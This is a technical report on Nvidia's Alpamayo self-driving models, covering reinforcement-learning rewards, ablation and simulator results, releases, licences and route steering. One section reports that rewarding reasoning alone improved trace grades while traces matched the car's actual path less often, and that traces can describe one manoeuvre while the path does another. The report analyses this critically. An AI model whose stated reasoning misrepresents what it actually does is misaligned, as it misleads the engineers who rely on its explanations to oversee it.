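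Reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs instead. Nvidia uses a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, each with a trace and a trajectory, and each output i receives a reward rᵢ. Subtracting the group's average reward r̄ gives the output's advantage Aᵢ, which determines its weight wᵢ:

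Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

wᵢ = exp(β · Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · Aⱼ)

The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the best outputs. Training then minimises this loss:

L = −E[ wᵢ · (log π(τᵢ) − λ · KL) ]

Here π(τᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to output τᵢ, so outputs with large weights gain the most probability. KL measures how far the model has moved from its fine-tuned version, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could start producing odd text that happens to get high rewards.

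Suppose four outputs for one scene receive rewards of 4, 2, 2 and 0. The average is 2, so the advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. With β = 0.5, the weights are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so the best output influences the model about seven times as much as the worst. Comparing outputs for the same scene matters because some scenes are harder than others. A reward of 2 may be poor on an empty road but the best of the group at a chaotic junction.

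This training takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate every output and another program has to grade it, so Nvidia trained on only part of the data. About half of the selected samples were ones where the model's probabilities differed greatly from the rewards, and the rest were chosen at random.

### Rewards for the text, the path and the match between them

For the first reward, a large language model grades the generated reasoning trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference trace. A 5 means that the behaviour and the causes fully agree with the reference, and a 0 means that the trace is unrelated or describes the opposite.

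A high grade therefore means that the trace agrees with a label, which another language model may have written. A trace can lose points for naming a real cause that the label omits. In Nvidia's design, the grader also receives the camera images from the last moment before the decision. *Alpamayo-R1* names two possible graders, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason and DeepSeek-R1, but doesn't specify which one produced the published grades, and DeepSeek-R1 can't process images.

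The second reward checks whether the text and the path match. Software converts the path into the same simple motions that the labelling process uses, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The output earns 1 point if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't find a recognisable decision in the text. The check ignores causes, so a model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slows down earns the point even if there is no pedestrian.

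The third reward concerns only the path:

r = λ₁ · ‖x_pred − x_human‖² + λ₂ · [collision] + λ₃ · J

The first term is the squared distance between the model's path and the human driver's. The second applies if the model's path hits something, and J measures jerk, or abrupt changes in acceleration. All three are undesirable, so their weights have to be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

### Better reasons with a worse match to the path

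Nvidia added the rewards one at a time to a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the output that the model rated most likely out of six.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Text matches motion (0–1) | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
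| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved a lot, but they matched the car's motion less often, and the path moved slightly further from the human driver's. This is probably because the text improved while the path stayed much the same. At a construction site, for example, the model before this training might describe ordinary traffic and plan to go straight, which is consistent. If it learns to write "nudge right" but still plans to go straight, its reasoning gets a higher grade but no longer matches its path.

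Adding the consistency reward raised the match to 0.85. It also brought the path 9% closer to the human driver's than imitation alone did. In one of Nvidia's examples, the earlier model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. After training with the consistency reward, the path included both the stop and the acceleration.

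The rate of close encounters fell clearly only when Nvidia added a direct reward for safety, from 6.2% with the first two rewards to 3.7% with all three. A path can therefore match its explanation and still pass too close to someone. The table has no error bars, so small differences, such as that between 5.8% and 6.2%, are hard to interpret.

The paper's abstract reports gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency, which come from the version trained without the safety reward. With all three rewards, the gains are 42% and 34%. It is unclear whether they carry over to the paths a car would follow. Nvidia probably measured trajectory tokens, because it picked the most likely output and that requires probabilities, whereas the finished model drives with its action expert.

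These results mean that a convincing trace gives an engineer only weak evidence that the model planned what it wrote. Even with all three rewards, 17% of outputs failed the consistency check, though some may have failed because the software could not interpret the text. This limit matters because Nvidia's reference page, *LLM Info*, presents human-readable causal explanations as Alpamayo's distinguishing feature.

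Passing the check doesn't prove that the stated cause was the real one. The action expert and the text both draw on the backbone's internal state, so the text and the path can match even if the text didn't influence the path. A better test is to change the text and see whether the path changes, as later experiments did. Engineers can still compare the manoeuvre stated in a trace with the path and the video.

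The mismatch also appeared outside Nvidia's own tests. In the forum post *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, dedarrow reported that the released Alpamayo 1, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, produced traces that described a nudge to the left while the path curved right.

### How much the reasons improved the paths

To measure the effect of reasoning itself, Nvidia fine-tuned versions of the same model on the same clips and varied the text each version generated before the path. One generated no text, another the simple motions, and a third a full CoC trace. The table gives minADE over six seconds for models with 0.5 billion parameters that also received route information.

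| Text before the path | CoC test clips | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple motions | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| CoC trace | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

On the hard cases, writing a full trace lowered the error by 12.6 centimetres, or nearly 13%. Writing only the motions produced about half of this gain, so some of the benefit seems to come from committing to a manoeuvre first, and the rest from adding the causes. The gain was smaller over the first three seconds, about 8%, perhaps because a decision to yield or change lanes takes time to affect the car's position.

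In a separate experiment, Nvidia found that increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered minADE by 11%. Increasing the training data from 500,000 to 2 million video segments, with the same number of training steps, lowered it by less than 1%. The 13% gain from text is large by comparison, but it was measured on a different test set, the hard cases, and has no error bars.

minADE also rewards variety, so writing a different trace for each path could lower the score by spreading the paths out rather than improving the model's first choice. Jeon and colleagues' finding that most of the variety in Alpamayo 1 comes from the random noise makes this less likely, but they studied a much larger model.

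### The simulator results and their error bars

Nvidia also compared a reasoning model with a trajectory-only model in AlpaSim, using 75 difficult scenes and no route information. The first version of *Alpamayo-R1* gives these results:

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounter rate | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
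| AlpaSim score, without close encounters from behind | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

That version's abstract describes the second row as a 25% reduction in close encounters. But the rate fell only from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, or from three scenes to just over two. A difference of one percentage point, with error bars of two and three points, is no evidence of an improvement.

The first row is stronger evidence, with a drop from about 13 scenes to 8. How much stronger depends on what the error bars mean, which the paper does not explain. If they are standard errors, the drop is 6 points with a standard error of 3.6, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If they are 95% intervals, the drop is clear for these scenes. There are only 75 scenes, so a different selection could still give a noticeably different result.

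The labels on these two rows may be swapped. *Alpamayo-R1* says in the abstract of its January 2026 revision that the 35% reduction is in close encounters, and no longer mentions the off-road rate there. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also gives 17% and 11% as the rates of close encounters.

The AlpaSim scores support the revised reading. Leaving out close encounters from behind raised the trajectory-only model's score from 0.38 to 0.86, so those encounters must have made up more than half of its failures. That is consistent with close encounters accounting for 17 of its 21 percentage points of failures, but not with only 4.

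If the revision is right, the off-road rate barely changed, and reasoning mainly reduced close encounters. Most of the encounters it avoided must have been with cars approaching from behind, because the two models score almost the same when those are excluded. Since the replayed cars behind could not brake, the reasoning model may have avoided these encounters by keeping closer to the human driver's pace. That would be an improvement, but not evidence that the model itself caused fewer dangerous situations.

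### Small models, two cameras and a time cost

None of these comparisons used the released 10B model. The hard-case results and the reward experiments come from 0.5B models, and the paper does not state the size of the model tested in the simulator. The experiments also used only the two front cameras, while the released model uses four.

Larger models may benefit more from reasoning. On the CoC test clips without route information, a reasoning trace lowered minADE by 1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters and by 7% at 3 billion. But Nvidia did not publish this comparison for its 7-billion-parameter model, and two sizes are too few to predict the effect in the released model.

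Reasoning also takes time. In Nvidia's timing test, the model took 99 milliseconds per decision, including 70 to write the trace. A version without the trace took 29 milliseconds. As future work, Nvidia suggests having the model write a trace only in risky or ambiguous situations.

Nvidia also used the model to drive a test car in city traffic and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention. For these drives, the paper gives no distance, number of trips, or comparison with a model that does not write reasons.

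## What Nvidia released in March 2026 and how it differs from Alpamayo 1

The downloadable version of Alpamayo 1 from December 2025 could do less than the one described in Nvidia's paper. It could not take route instructions or answer questions, and it had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, added all three and also accepts a varying number of cameras.

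### From the first weights to the March release

According to the Alpamayo 1 model card, Nvidia released the first weights on 3 December 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Nvidia launched the model publicly a month later at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas, where it also introduced the model's new name. In a press release of 5 January, Nvidia (2026) presented the model together with AlpaSim and a public set of driving recordings. It said future models would have more flexible inputs and outputs and "options for commercial usage".

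Nvidia announced Alpamayo 1.5 on Monday 16 March, but at first nobody could download it. Readers found that the links to the weights and code in Nvidia's blog post led to error pages. Marco Pavone, who leads Nvidia's research on self-driving cars, told one of them to check back early the next week, and later wrote that the links worked. The model card gives 19 March as the release date, but if Pavone's estimate was right, access opened a few days later.

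Other parts of the release arrived later than announced. In its press release of 16 March, Nvidia wrote that the Alpamayo collection "now includes" scripts for further training, but the code repository dates them to April. The first scripts were for Alpamayo 1, with a version for Alpamayo 1.5 to follow "soon". According to the blog post, written reasons for part of the public dataset were available that day, but readers could not find them until later.

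Two more items were still "coming soon" in March: software that writes Chain of Causation labels automatically and a benchmark of unusual driving situations. Nvidia's reference page listed both as available in August.

### What the first weights lacked

*Alpamayo-R1* describes experiments with several versions of the model, and Nvidia did not publish the most complete one. In the code repository for Alpamayo 1, Nvidia compares the release with the paper feature by feature. The reasoning traces, the backbone with its action expert and the 6.4-second trajectory were all included. Four things were missing:

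- weights from reinforcement learning
- route instructions as an input
- meta-actions, which are short labels for a manoeuvre, such as "yield" or "change lanes"
- answers to general questions about a scene

According to the repository, Nvidia had experimented with route instructions, meta-actions and questions but left them out of Alpamayo 1, without a stated reason. The model card lists "user commands" as a text input for Alpamayo 1, but the repository describes the model as using only camera video and motion history.

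Many of the paper's results therefore don't apply to the model people could download. The gain from reasoning on hard cases came from models that received route information, and the better match between text and path came from reinforcement learning. The downloadable Alpamayo 1 had neither, so researchers couldn't use it to check these results.

Nvidia had already tried much of what was new in Alpamayo 1.5 in 2025: route instructions, question answering and reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 also doesn't include meta-actions, which Nvidia lists on its reference page only for Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model whose weights came out in August 2026.

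### The two models side by side

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date on the model card | 3 December 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Backbone built from | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Parameters (backbone + action expert) | 8.2 + 2.3 billion | 8.2 + 2.3 billion |
| Recorded driving in the training data | 80,000 hours | 80,000 hours |
| Reasoning traces in the training data | 700,000 | 3 million |
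| Public datasets in the training data | None listed | 17 listed |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Route instructions | No | Yes |
| Questions about a scene | No | Yes |
| Cameras | Four | Four by default, other numbers possible |
| Trajectory | 64 points over 6.4 seconds | 64 points over 6.4 seconds |

Despite their different names, the backbones of Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 probably have the same structure and differ in the training they received before Nvidia taught them to drive. Nvidia's model cards give 8.2 billion parameters for both, and Jeon and colleagues found that the code of Alpamayo 1 already builds on Qwen3-VL. *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, a practical guide on a personal website, instead lists a 7-billion-parameter backbone based on Qwen2.5-VL for Alpamayo 1 and an 8-billion-parameter one based on the newer Qwen3-VL for Alpamayo 1.5.

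The guide also mentions that Cosmos-Reason2 can process 256,000 tokens at once, up from 16,000. This makes little difference to driving, because the standard input is at most 3,424 tokens.

The number of reasoning traces rose from 700,000 to 3 million. Nvidia's reference page lists 3 million for both models, but the first model's card and the 2025 paper both give 700,000 for Alpamayo 1. As before, people wrote some of the traces and vision-language models wrote others. Nvidia adds "heuristic rules" to the labelling methods in the Alpamayo 1.5 card, but doesn't explain what the rules do or what share of the labels people checked.

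The 17 public datasets are new too, and include LingoQA, which Nvidia also uses to test the model. Some of this data probably supports the new question-answering feature, since training a model only to explain its own manoeuvres does little to prepare it for other questions.

Nvidia has published little about the reinforcement learning, because it has released only a model card, blog posts and code for Alpamayo 1.5, not a paper. The guide describes three rewards, for reasoning, consistency and trajectory quality, but these come from the 2025 paper, and Nvidia may have changed them for the larger model. The model card repeats the paper's gains from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and includes a leftover note to "update the number when have 10B model".

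In the blog post, Nvidia credits reinforcement learning with "particular improvements". That may well be true, but the company also changed the backbone, the number of traces and the mix of datasets. Nvidia did not release a version of Alpamayo 1.5 without the reinforcement learning, so comparing Alpamayo 1 with Alpamayo 1.5 shows only the combined effect of all these changes.

A developer can ask Alpamayo 1.5 a question by calling a separate function that returns text instead of a trajectory. The guide's example is "What hazards are visible ahead?" Nvidia suggests using the answers to sort and label recordings. A company with a million clips could ask whether each one shows roadworks. In the press release, Nvidia also mentions "querying model decisions". The backbone would answer a question such as "Why did you brake?" with new text generated after the fact, so the answer deserves even more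 caution than a reasoning trace, which comes before the path and can influence it.

### Inputs and outputs

Both models use the same format for driving data. The cameras supply images at 1920 by 1080 pixels, which are shrunk to about one-eleventh as many pixels for the vision encoder. Each point in the motion history has three coordinates and a 3-by-3 matrix describing which way the car was facing. The images and motion data also need timestamps so that the software can line them up.

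The trajectory points have the same format, with 12 numbers each. All 768 numbers are derived from the action expert's 128 controls. The other output is variable-length text. Nvidia's reasoning labels are in English.

Neither model uses data from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Nvidia warns in the Alpamayo 1 repository that the model lacks "critical real-world sensor inputs" and backup safety mechanisms, and that it is "not a fully fledged driving stack". Alpamayo 1.5 adds text inputs and optional cameras, but no other kind of sensor.

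None of the four default cameras points backwards. The cars that recorded Nvidia's public dataset had three more cameras facing the rear. Without them, the default set-up lacks views that a human driver would check before changing lanes, and the model has little chance to detect a car closing in from behind.

### Other numbers of cameras

Alpamayo 1.5 can run with more or fewer cameras. Nvidia presents this as a way to use one model across vehicles with different sensors, and the code comes with a notebook for trying it out.

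The standard vision encoder makes this fairly easy because it handles each image separately, so an extra camera makes the backbone's input longer but doesn't require a new network. For example, the three rear cameras would add 12 images and up to 2,304 tokens. That would make the input about two-thirds longer and take more time and memory to process.

In the model card, Nvidia says it "primarily trained and only tested" Alpamayo 1.5 with the default four cameras. The training recordings came from vehicles with two to six cameras, so the model may have had some training with other numbers. According to the guide, accuracy will probably fall when cameras are missing, more at a complex junction than on a straight motorway. This is plausible, but the guide gives no measurements.

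Cameras on a different vehicle may also differ in position and lens. A lorry's front camera sits higher than a saloon's, so the same stretch of road appears in a different part of the image, and a lens with a different field of view changes how large everything looks. The press release mentions "configurable camera parameters", which might address this, but the model card lists no input for a camera's position or lens, so it is unclear how much the model itself can adjust. Anyone using other cameras should expect to test the model again, and probably to train it further on recordings from those cameras.

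### How much of the release was open

Developers can download the weights of both models after accepting the terms on Hugging Face. They can also read and change the code, which Nvidia published under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. With the weights and code, they can run the models on their own machines, measure what goes on inside them and train them further. Several of the outside studies in this report depended on that access.

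The released materials are not enough to rebuild the model from scratch, because Nvidia keeps most of the training data private. The company calls Alpamayo "open source" in the headline of its January press release, but its own reference page lists "Alpamayo is open source" as a common error. According to that page, the weights are open, the code is open source, and the 80,000 hours of training recordings are private.

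The public dataset is much smaller. Nvidia originally listed 310,895 clips of 20 seconds each, or 1,727 hours, about 2% of the private total. By August 2026 the dataset had shrunk to 306,152 clips, or 1,701 hours. Half of the clips come from the United States and the rest from 24 countries in the European Union. None come from Britain, China, India or Japan, so developers there would need other recordings to adapt the model to local roads.

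The dataset still offers researchers a rich set of sensor data. Every clip has video from seven cameras, nearly all have lidar, and about half have radar. A team could use the lidar to check distances that the model has to estimate from images alone.

Nvidia's pages give different accounts of how the public recordings relate to the private ones. On the product page for developers, Nvidia says the public dataset contains "a subset of the data used to train and evaluate" Alpamayo 1.5, but on the reference page it calls the dataset "a separate artifact". The difference matters when testing the model on public clips, because a model can do better on recordings it was trained on. Nvidia's *Which self-driving car platforms have open licensing that allows commercial use* (2026) also wrongly lists the public dataset at 80,000 hours and more than a billion images, which are the figures for the private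 data.

### What the dataset licence forbids

The dataset has its own licence, much stricter than the code's. It allows companies and researchers to use the recordings only for their internal development of self-driving and driver-assistance systems, and only "using NVIDIA technology". They may not pass the recordings on or create derivative works from them. Nvidia can revoke the permission.

The permission also expires 12 months after the first download, and the user must then destroy all copies. *NVIDIA Alpamayo* describes the 12-month term as renewing automatically, but the licence text from November 2025 contains no such clause. Under that text, a team that downloaded the recordings in the month they were released would have had to delete them or accept the terms again in autumn 2026.

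Another clause counts "any results of benchmarking" relating to the dataset as Nvidia's confidential information, which users may not disclose to outsiders. Read literally, this would stop researchers from publishing test results on the public clips. Nvidia evidently does not want that, since it recommends the dataset for research and runs public leaderboards for AlpaSim and for reasoning about unusual situations. But the clause gives careful universities a reason to ask for written permission before publishing.

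Some of the other bans protect people who appear in the videos. Users may not try to identify anyone, track number plates, or use the recordings to help the police enforce traffic laws.

### The human-checked labels

Nvidia's reasoning labels for the public dataset are the part of the release closest to the training material described in the 2025 paper. By August 2026 there were 1,728 human-verified labels for 1,450 training clips and 349 for 290 validation clips. Nvidia reserves the test clips' labels for its public competition on reasoning.

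The 2,077 labels amount to about one for every 1,400 of the 3 million traces behind Alpamayo 1.5. They are enough to show what a good trace looks like, to check a model's reasoning on a few hundred clips, or to fine-tune a model that already uses the format, but training a new model to reason about driving would take far more.

Nvidia's automatic labeller, which works much like the one in the 2025 paper, fills part of that gap. Developers can use either a commercial model over the internet or a version of Qwen on their own computers to write the causes. No person checks the labels unless the developer arranges it, so they may contain the invented or irrelevant causes that Nvidia's human auditors look for.

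### From a research licence to commercial use

Nvidia first released the weights of Alpamayo 1 for non-commercial use only. Companies could build products with the code, but not with the trained model.

Alpamayo 1.5 started under the same non-commercial restriction as Alpamayo 1. *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, as it stood in May, places the weights of both models under Nvidia's non-commercial licence and quotes a clause that limits them to "research or evaluation purposes". The current model card for Alpamayo 1.5 can suggest that the model launched under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, because it lists that licence just above the release date of 19 March. However, Nvidia updated the card in July 2026.

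The guide is a third-party source, but Nvidia's later statements support it. When Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026, it wrote that it had "initially introduced" the earlier models for research and development, and that it was now applying OpenMDW to the whole family. The reference page also describes the non-commercial label as correct when the models first came out. In July, the licence field on Nvidia's Hugging Face page for Alpamayo 1.5 contained only "other", which would fit either licence, so it doesn't show when the licence changed. The change most likely happened between May and the start of August.

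The early license terms were poorly suited to the model's main purpose, distillation. According to the guide, a distilled model would inherit the non-commercial restriction, and only Nvidia and its affiliates could use the weights commercially. In March, a carmaker could use Alpamayo 1.5 to test whether distillation worked, but would have needed a separate agreement with Nvidia to sell a car with the distilled model.

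OpenMDW-1.1 removes that obstacle by allowing commercial use, fine-tuning and redistribution. It puts no conditions on what people do with the model's outputs. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and the notices of origin. A company that sues over patents or copyright in the model can lose its rights under the licence.

The new licence doesn't cover the public dataset. Nvidia's model licence allows a carmaker to distil Alpamayo 1.5 using recordings from its own fleet and sell the result. If the carmaker uses Nvidia's public clips, the 12-month limit and the requirement to use Nvidia technology still apply to those clips.

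Some wording from before the change remains. In June 2026 the repository for Alpamayo 1 still had "No" as the answer to a question about commercial use. Nvidia acknowledges such leftovers on its reference page and tells readers to rely on the licence tags and the August announcement instead.

### The packaged version

Nvidia sells and distributes many models as NIMs, packages that contain a model and the software needed to run it on a server. Its reference page is inconsistent about whether Alpamayo has one. A table near the top says Alpamayo 1.5 "is available as a NIM endpoint". Further down, the page says there is "no hosted Alpamayo endpoint or NIM microservice", and a list of common errors repeats that no Alpamayo NIM exists as of August 2026.

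Nvidia's software catalogue does list a NIM for Alpamayo 1.5, a download of about 21 gigabytes with the version number 1.0.0. The entry dates from 26 August, so parts of the reference page may be older. The page may also fail to distinguish a package that developers run on their own servers from a hosted service that Nvidia would run for them, and the catalogue entry is evidence only of the package.

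The model in the package is under OpenMDW-1.1, but the surrounding software is under Nvidia's proprietary licence, which brings back some of the restrictions that OpenMDW removed. Developers can avoid those terms by running the weights from Hugging Face with the open-source code.

### Download counts

Nvidia has published several figures for Alpamayo's popularity:

| Date | Figure | What Nvidia counted |
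|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2026 | More than 100,000 | "Researchers and developers" who downloaded Alpamayo 1 |
| 4 August 2026 | More than 500,000 | Downloads of Alpamayo on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | More than 600,000 | Downloads of Alpamayo on Hugging Face |

The March figure is probably a count of downloads too. In March, the Hugging Face page for Alpamayo 1 showed 21,119 downloads over the previous month. At that rate, the model would have had about 74,000 downloads in the three and a half months since December, and the CES launch in January could easily account for the rest. It would be surprising if 100,000 different people had downloaded a model that needs a high-end graphics card and is useful mainly to driving researchers.

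A model can have more downloads than users because one team can download it many times. If a laboratory starts 50 temporary cloud servers for an experiment and each one downloads the weights, the counter can rise by 50. Other downloads come from people who try the example once or never get it to run.

The August figures also cover the whole family, including Alpamayo 2 Super, so they do not show how many times Alpamayo 1.5 was downloaded. They are even weaker evidence of use in cars on the road, and Pavone has cautioned against treating downloads or experiments as confirmed use in production.

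## What steerable means in Alpamayo 1.5

Developers couldn't give the released Alpamayo 1 a route, so at a junction it could only predict what a driver might do. Matt Cragun, a product director at Nvidia, told Rubloff (2026) in *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams* that Nvidia made version 1.5 steerable because developers had said they couldn't deploy the model without a way to guide it to specific decisions, such as turning right at the next corner.

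Nvidia promised more than route commands. It wrote in its March press release that developers can "steer behavior and specify constraints directly through navigation and text prompts". A marketing page from May, NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for AV teams* (2026), presents text prompts as a way to set "behavioral policies" without changing the model's weights. A route command picks one of several ordinary manoeuvres, whereas a constraint, such as never going above 30 km/h, has to hold whatever else happens. Route commands are much better documented than constraints.

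### What developers can change with text

"Steerable" could refer to at least four abilities:

| Ability | Example | Support in Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route command | "Turn left in 200m" | Yes, as a text input |
| Obeying a behavioural limit | "Stay below 30 km/h" | Promised, but without an example or a test |
| Answering questions about a scene | "What hazards are visible ahead?" | Yes, but the answer doesn't change the path |
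| Learning new preferences | Leaving more room for cyclists | Yes, through further training |

The model card supports the first row. It lists "user commands and navigation guidance" as text inputs, and navigation guidance (route instructions in words) also appears in the training data. The card doesn't explain what a user command is or how it differs from navigation guidance. Nvidia's reference page describes the feature more narrowly, as conditioning the path on "natural-language navigation commands".

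The examples are narrow too. The guide *NVIDIA Alpamayo* suggests commands for turning left at the next intersection, merging into the right lane in 200 metres and stopping at a pedestrian crossing. Each command covers one manoeuvre at one place, and none sets a limit that stays in force.

The model may have had some training on freer language. Its model card lists 17 public datasets, including Talk2Car, which pairs street scenes with free-form commands (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026, *Instructions Before Actions*). But Nvidia doesn't explain whether the model learned to follow these commands when driving or only to understand them.

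Other software also has to store any limit that lasts, because Alpamayo 1.5 receives a 0.4-second window of video and about 1.5 seconds of past motion, but nothing from earlier prompts. If a passenger asks the car to stay below 30 km/h until it has passed the school, that software has to repeat the limit in every prompt and remove it after the school. It also has to keep track of instructions with several stages, such as visiting one parking space and then another.

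Further training can change the model's driving much more thoroughly. In its March blog post, Nvidia offers scripts for reinforcement learning with custom rewards, which could favour "desired driving behaviors". A company could reward paths that leave more room for cyclists, for example. Unlike steering a finished model with a prompt, this produces a new set of weights. For reinforcement learning, *NVIDIA Alpamayo* recommends at least eight data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a single 24-gigabyte card can run the model.

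### One command from text to path

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h, and the route software sends Nvidia's example command, "turn left in 200m".

The software first splits the command into about eight tokens. Jeon and colleagues found that the code of Alpamayo 1 uses a lookup table to turn each text token, and each token representing the car's past motion, into a list of numbers. The command comes after the images in the input.

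The images come before the command in the input, so their stored keys and values are the same whatever the command is. The command can affect the path only through its own tokens and the tokens after it.

Next, the backbone writes a reasoning trace, such as "Turn left to follow the route after yielding to the oncoming car". The action expert then reads the stored state. The command can influence the action expert through the trace and probably also directly through the command's own tokens.

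The action expert uses flow matching to produce accelerations and curvatures. For a left turn with a radius of 15 metres, the curvature should be about 0.067 per metre. At 5 metres per second, the quarter circle takes 4.7 seconds, so the whole turn fits into the 6.4-second trajectory.

In this example, however, the correct path continues straight ahead, perhaps moving into the left lane. At 50 km/h the car covers 89 metres in 6.4 seconds, so the trajectory ends more than 100 metres before the junction. A model that ignored the command could produce the same path, so nobody can tell from this output alone whether the command had any effect.

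The route software also has to update the distance as the car moves. After 50 metres, it needs to send "turn left in 150m", because the model has no record of when the first command arrived.

If the car drives straight through a junction after a command to turn left, developers can test which part of the model failed to act on the command. *VLADriveBench* describes a method in which researchers replace the model's reasoning trace with their own text. If they keep the images and the random numbers the same, any change in the path comes from the new text. If a trace about turning left makes the path turn but the command alone does not, the backbone probably failed to carry the command into its reasoning. If the path still goes straight with the new trace, the action expert is giving the text too little weight.

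### Making a command count for more

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a command without retraining the model. The model predicts once with the command and once without it, and the software amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

The simulator driver for Alpamayo 2 Super has a setting for classifier-free guidance, which Nvidia leaves off by default. The evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 has one is indirect. *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, a guide to Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, lists a memory requirement for generating several paths "with CFG", the usual abbreviation for classifier-free guidance. Only 1.5 accepts route commands, so the option is probably in 1.5's code. Nvidia doesn't mention it in the model card or the March announcements.

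The method comes from image generation. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans trained a network to generate images of a requested class, such as a breed of dog. During training they randomly removed the class label from some examples, so the same network also learned to generate images without a label. Removing the label from 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and removing it from half worked worse. A driving model likewise needs training both with and without route commands.

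In a model that uses flow matching, the combined prediction is:

v = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the direction the action expert predicts without the command, v₁ is the direction it predicts with the command, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 the command has no effect, at w = 1 the model works as usual, and above 1 the command has a stronger effect. In Ho and Salimans's version of the formula, w is one lower for the same effect.

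Here is a toy case for a single curvature value, with invented numbers. Without a command the prediction is v₀ = 0, and with "turn left" it is v₁ = 0.02. If w = 1.5, then:

v = 0 + 1.5 × (0.02 − 0) = 0.03

If the random starting value is 0 and the predictions stay the same through all ten steps of flow matching, the final curvature is 0.03 per metre instead of 0.02. The radius of the turn therefore shrinks from 50 to 33 metres, and after 20 metres the car has turned by 34 degrees instead of 23.

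This helps if the model responds to commands too weakly, but on a bend with a radius of 50 metres the stronger path would leave the lane. If the two predictions are the same, guidance has no effect, because their difference is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any w. If the command shifts the prediction the wrong way, guidance makes the error bigger.

Ho and Salimans found a similar trade-off in images. Stronger guidance produced clearer examples of the requested class but less variety, and at high strength the colours became oversaturated. In one set of tests, a score for how recognisable the images were rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at the highest strength. The measured difference between the images as a whole and real ones fell slightly at first, from 1.80 to 1.55, then rose to 26. In driving, less variety may be fine when every path is supposed to turn left, but the paths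 still need to resemble real driving.

The extra predictions also take time and memory. The action expert runs twice in each of the ten steps, and the software stores the backbone's state for both versions of the input. *NVIDIA Alpamayo* lists about 40 gigabytes of memory for 16 trajectories and about 60 with guidance. For Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia specifies two graphics processors with at least 70 gigabytes.

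The added time depends on whether the predictions with and without the command share a reasoning trace. If they do, guidance would mainly double the time for flow matching, which was about 9 milliseconds for five steps in Nvidia's 2025 tests. But a trace written with the command may already mention the left turn, so the command could still influence the prediction meant to exclude it. Writing a second trace without the command would avoid this but add about 70 milliseconds.

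### What the route comparison measured

Nvidia has published one result on the value of route information, from a small early model. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a reasoning model with 0.5 billion parameters had a minADE of 0.955 metres without route information and 0.794 metres with it, a 17% reduction. This 16-centimetre improvement is about four times the improvement from adding a reasoning trace on the same clips when the model already had the route.

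It makes sense that the route helps so much. Before a junction with three exits, a model without a route might send two of its six paths towards each exit. If the route shows that the driver turned left, the model can send all six that way, and the closest of six left turns will usually be nearer to the path the driver took than the closest of two.

The result shows that the small model used the route to predict what a human driver did, but not that it would obey a different command, because an open-loop test only scores the model against the path the driver took. Other cues usually match the route. A driver about to turn left has often slowed down and moved into the left-turn lane, so the command mostly confirms what the model can already infer. The test includes no commands to go straight on from that position or to turn into a closed street.

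*Cartender* (2026), a paper on training driving models with alternative commands, points out more generally that each scene was recorded only once, with one outcome, so a model that ignores the command can match the recordings as well as one that obeys it whatever the scene looks like. The improvement reported in *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that Nvidia's small model did not ignore the route completely, but it leaves open how the model would weigh an unusual command against what the cameras show.

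This problem has shown up in other driving models. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, collected 14,918 junction scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark and identified every direction a car could take in each. They gave planners commands other than the one the human driver had followed. Hydra-MDP, which picks the best-scoring path from a fixed list, ignored more than 30% of these commands, although planners of this type follow the original commands well. Ordinary NAVSIM tests had not exposed the fault because they pair each scene with a single command.

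### Replaying a scene with a different command

In its March blog post, Nvidia suggests that developers use Alpamayo 1.5 in a similar way, to "assess alternative outcomes" by changing the navigation command. For example, they could take a recording in which the driver went straight and run the model on it three times, with the commands "turn left", "go straight" and "turn right". The images and the car's past motion stay the same, and each run produces a trace and a path.

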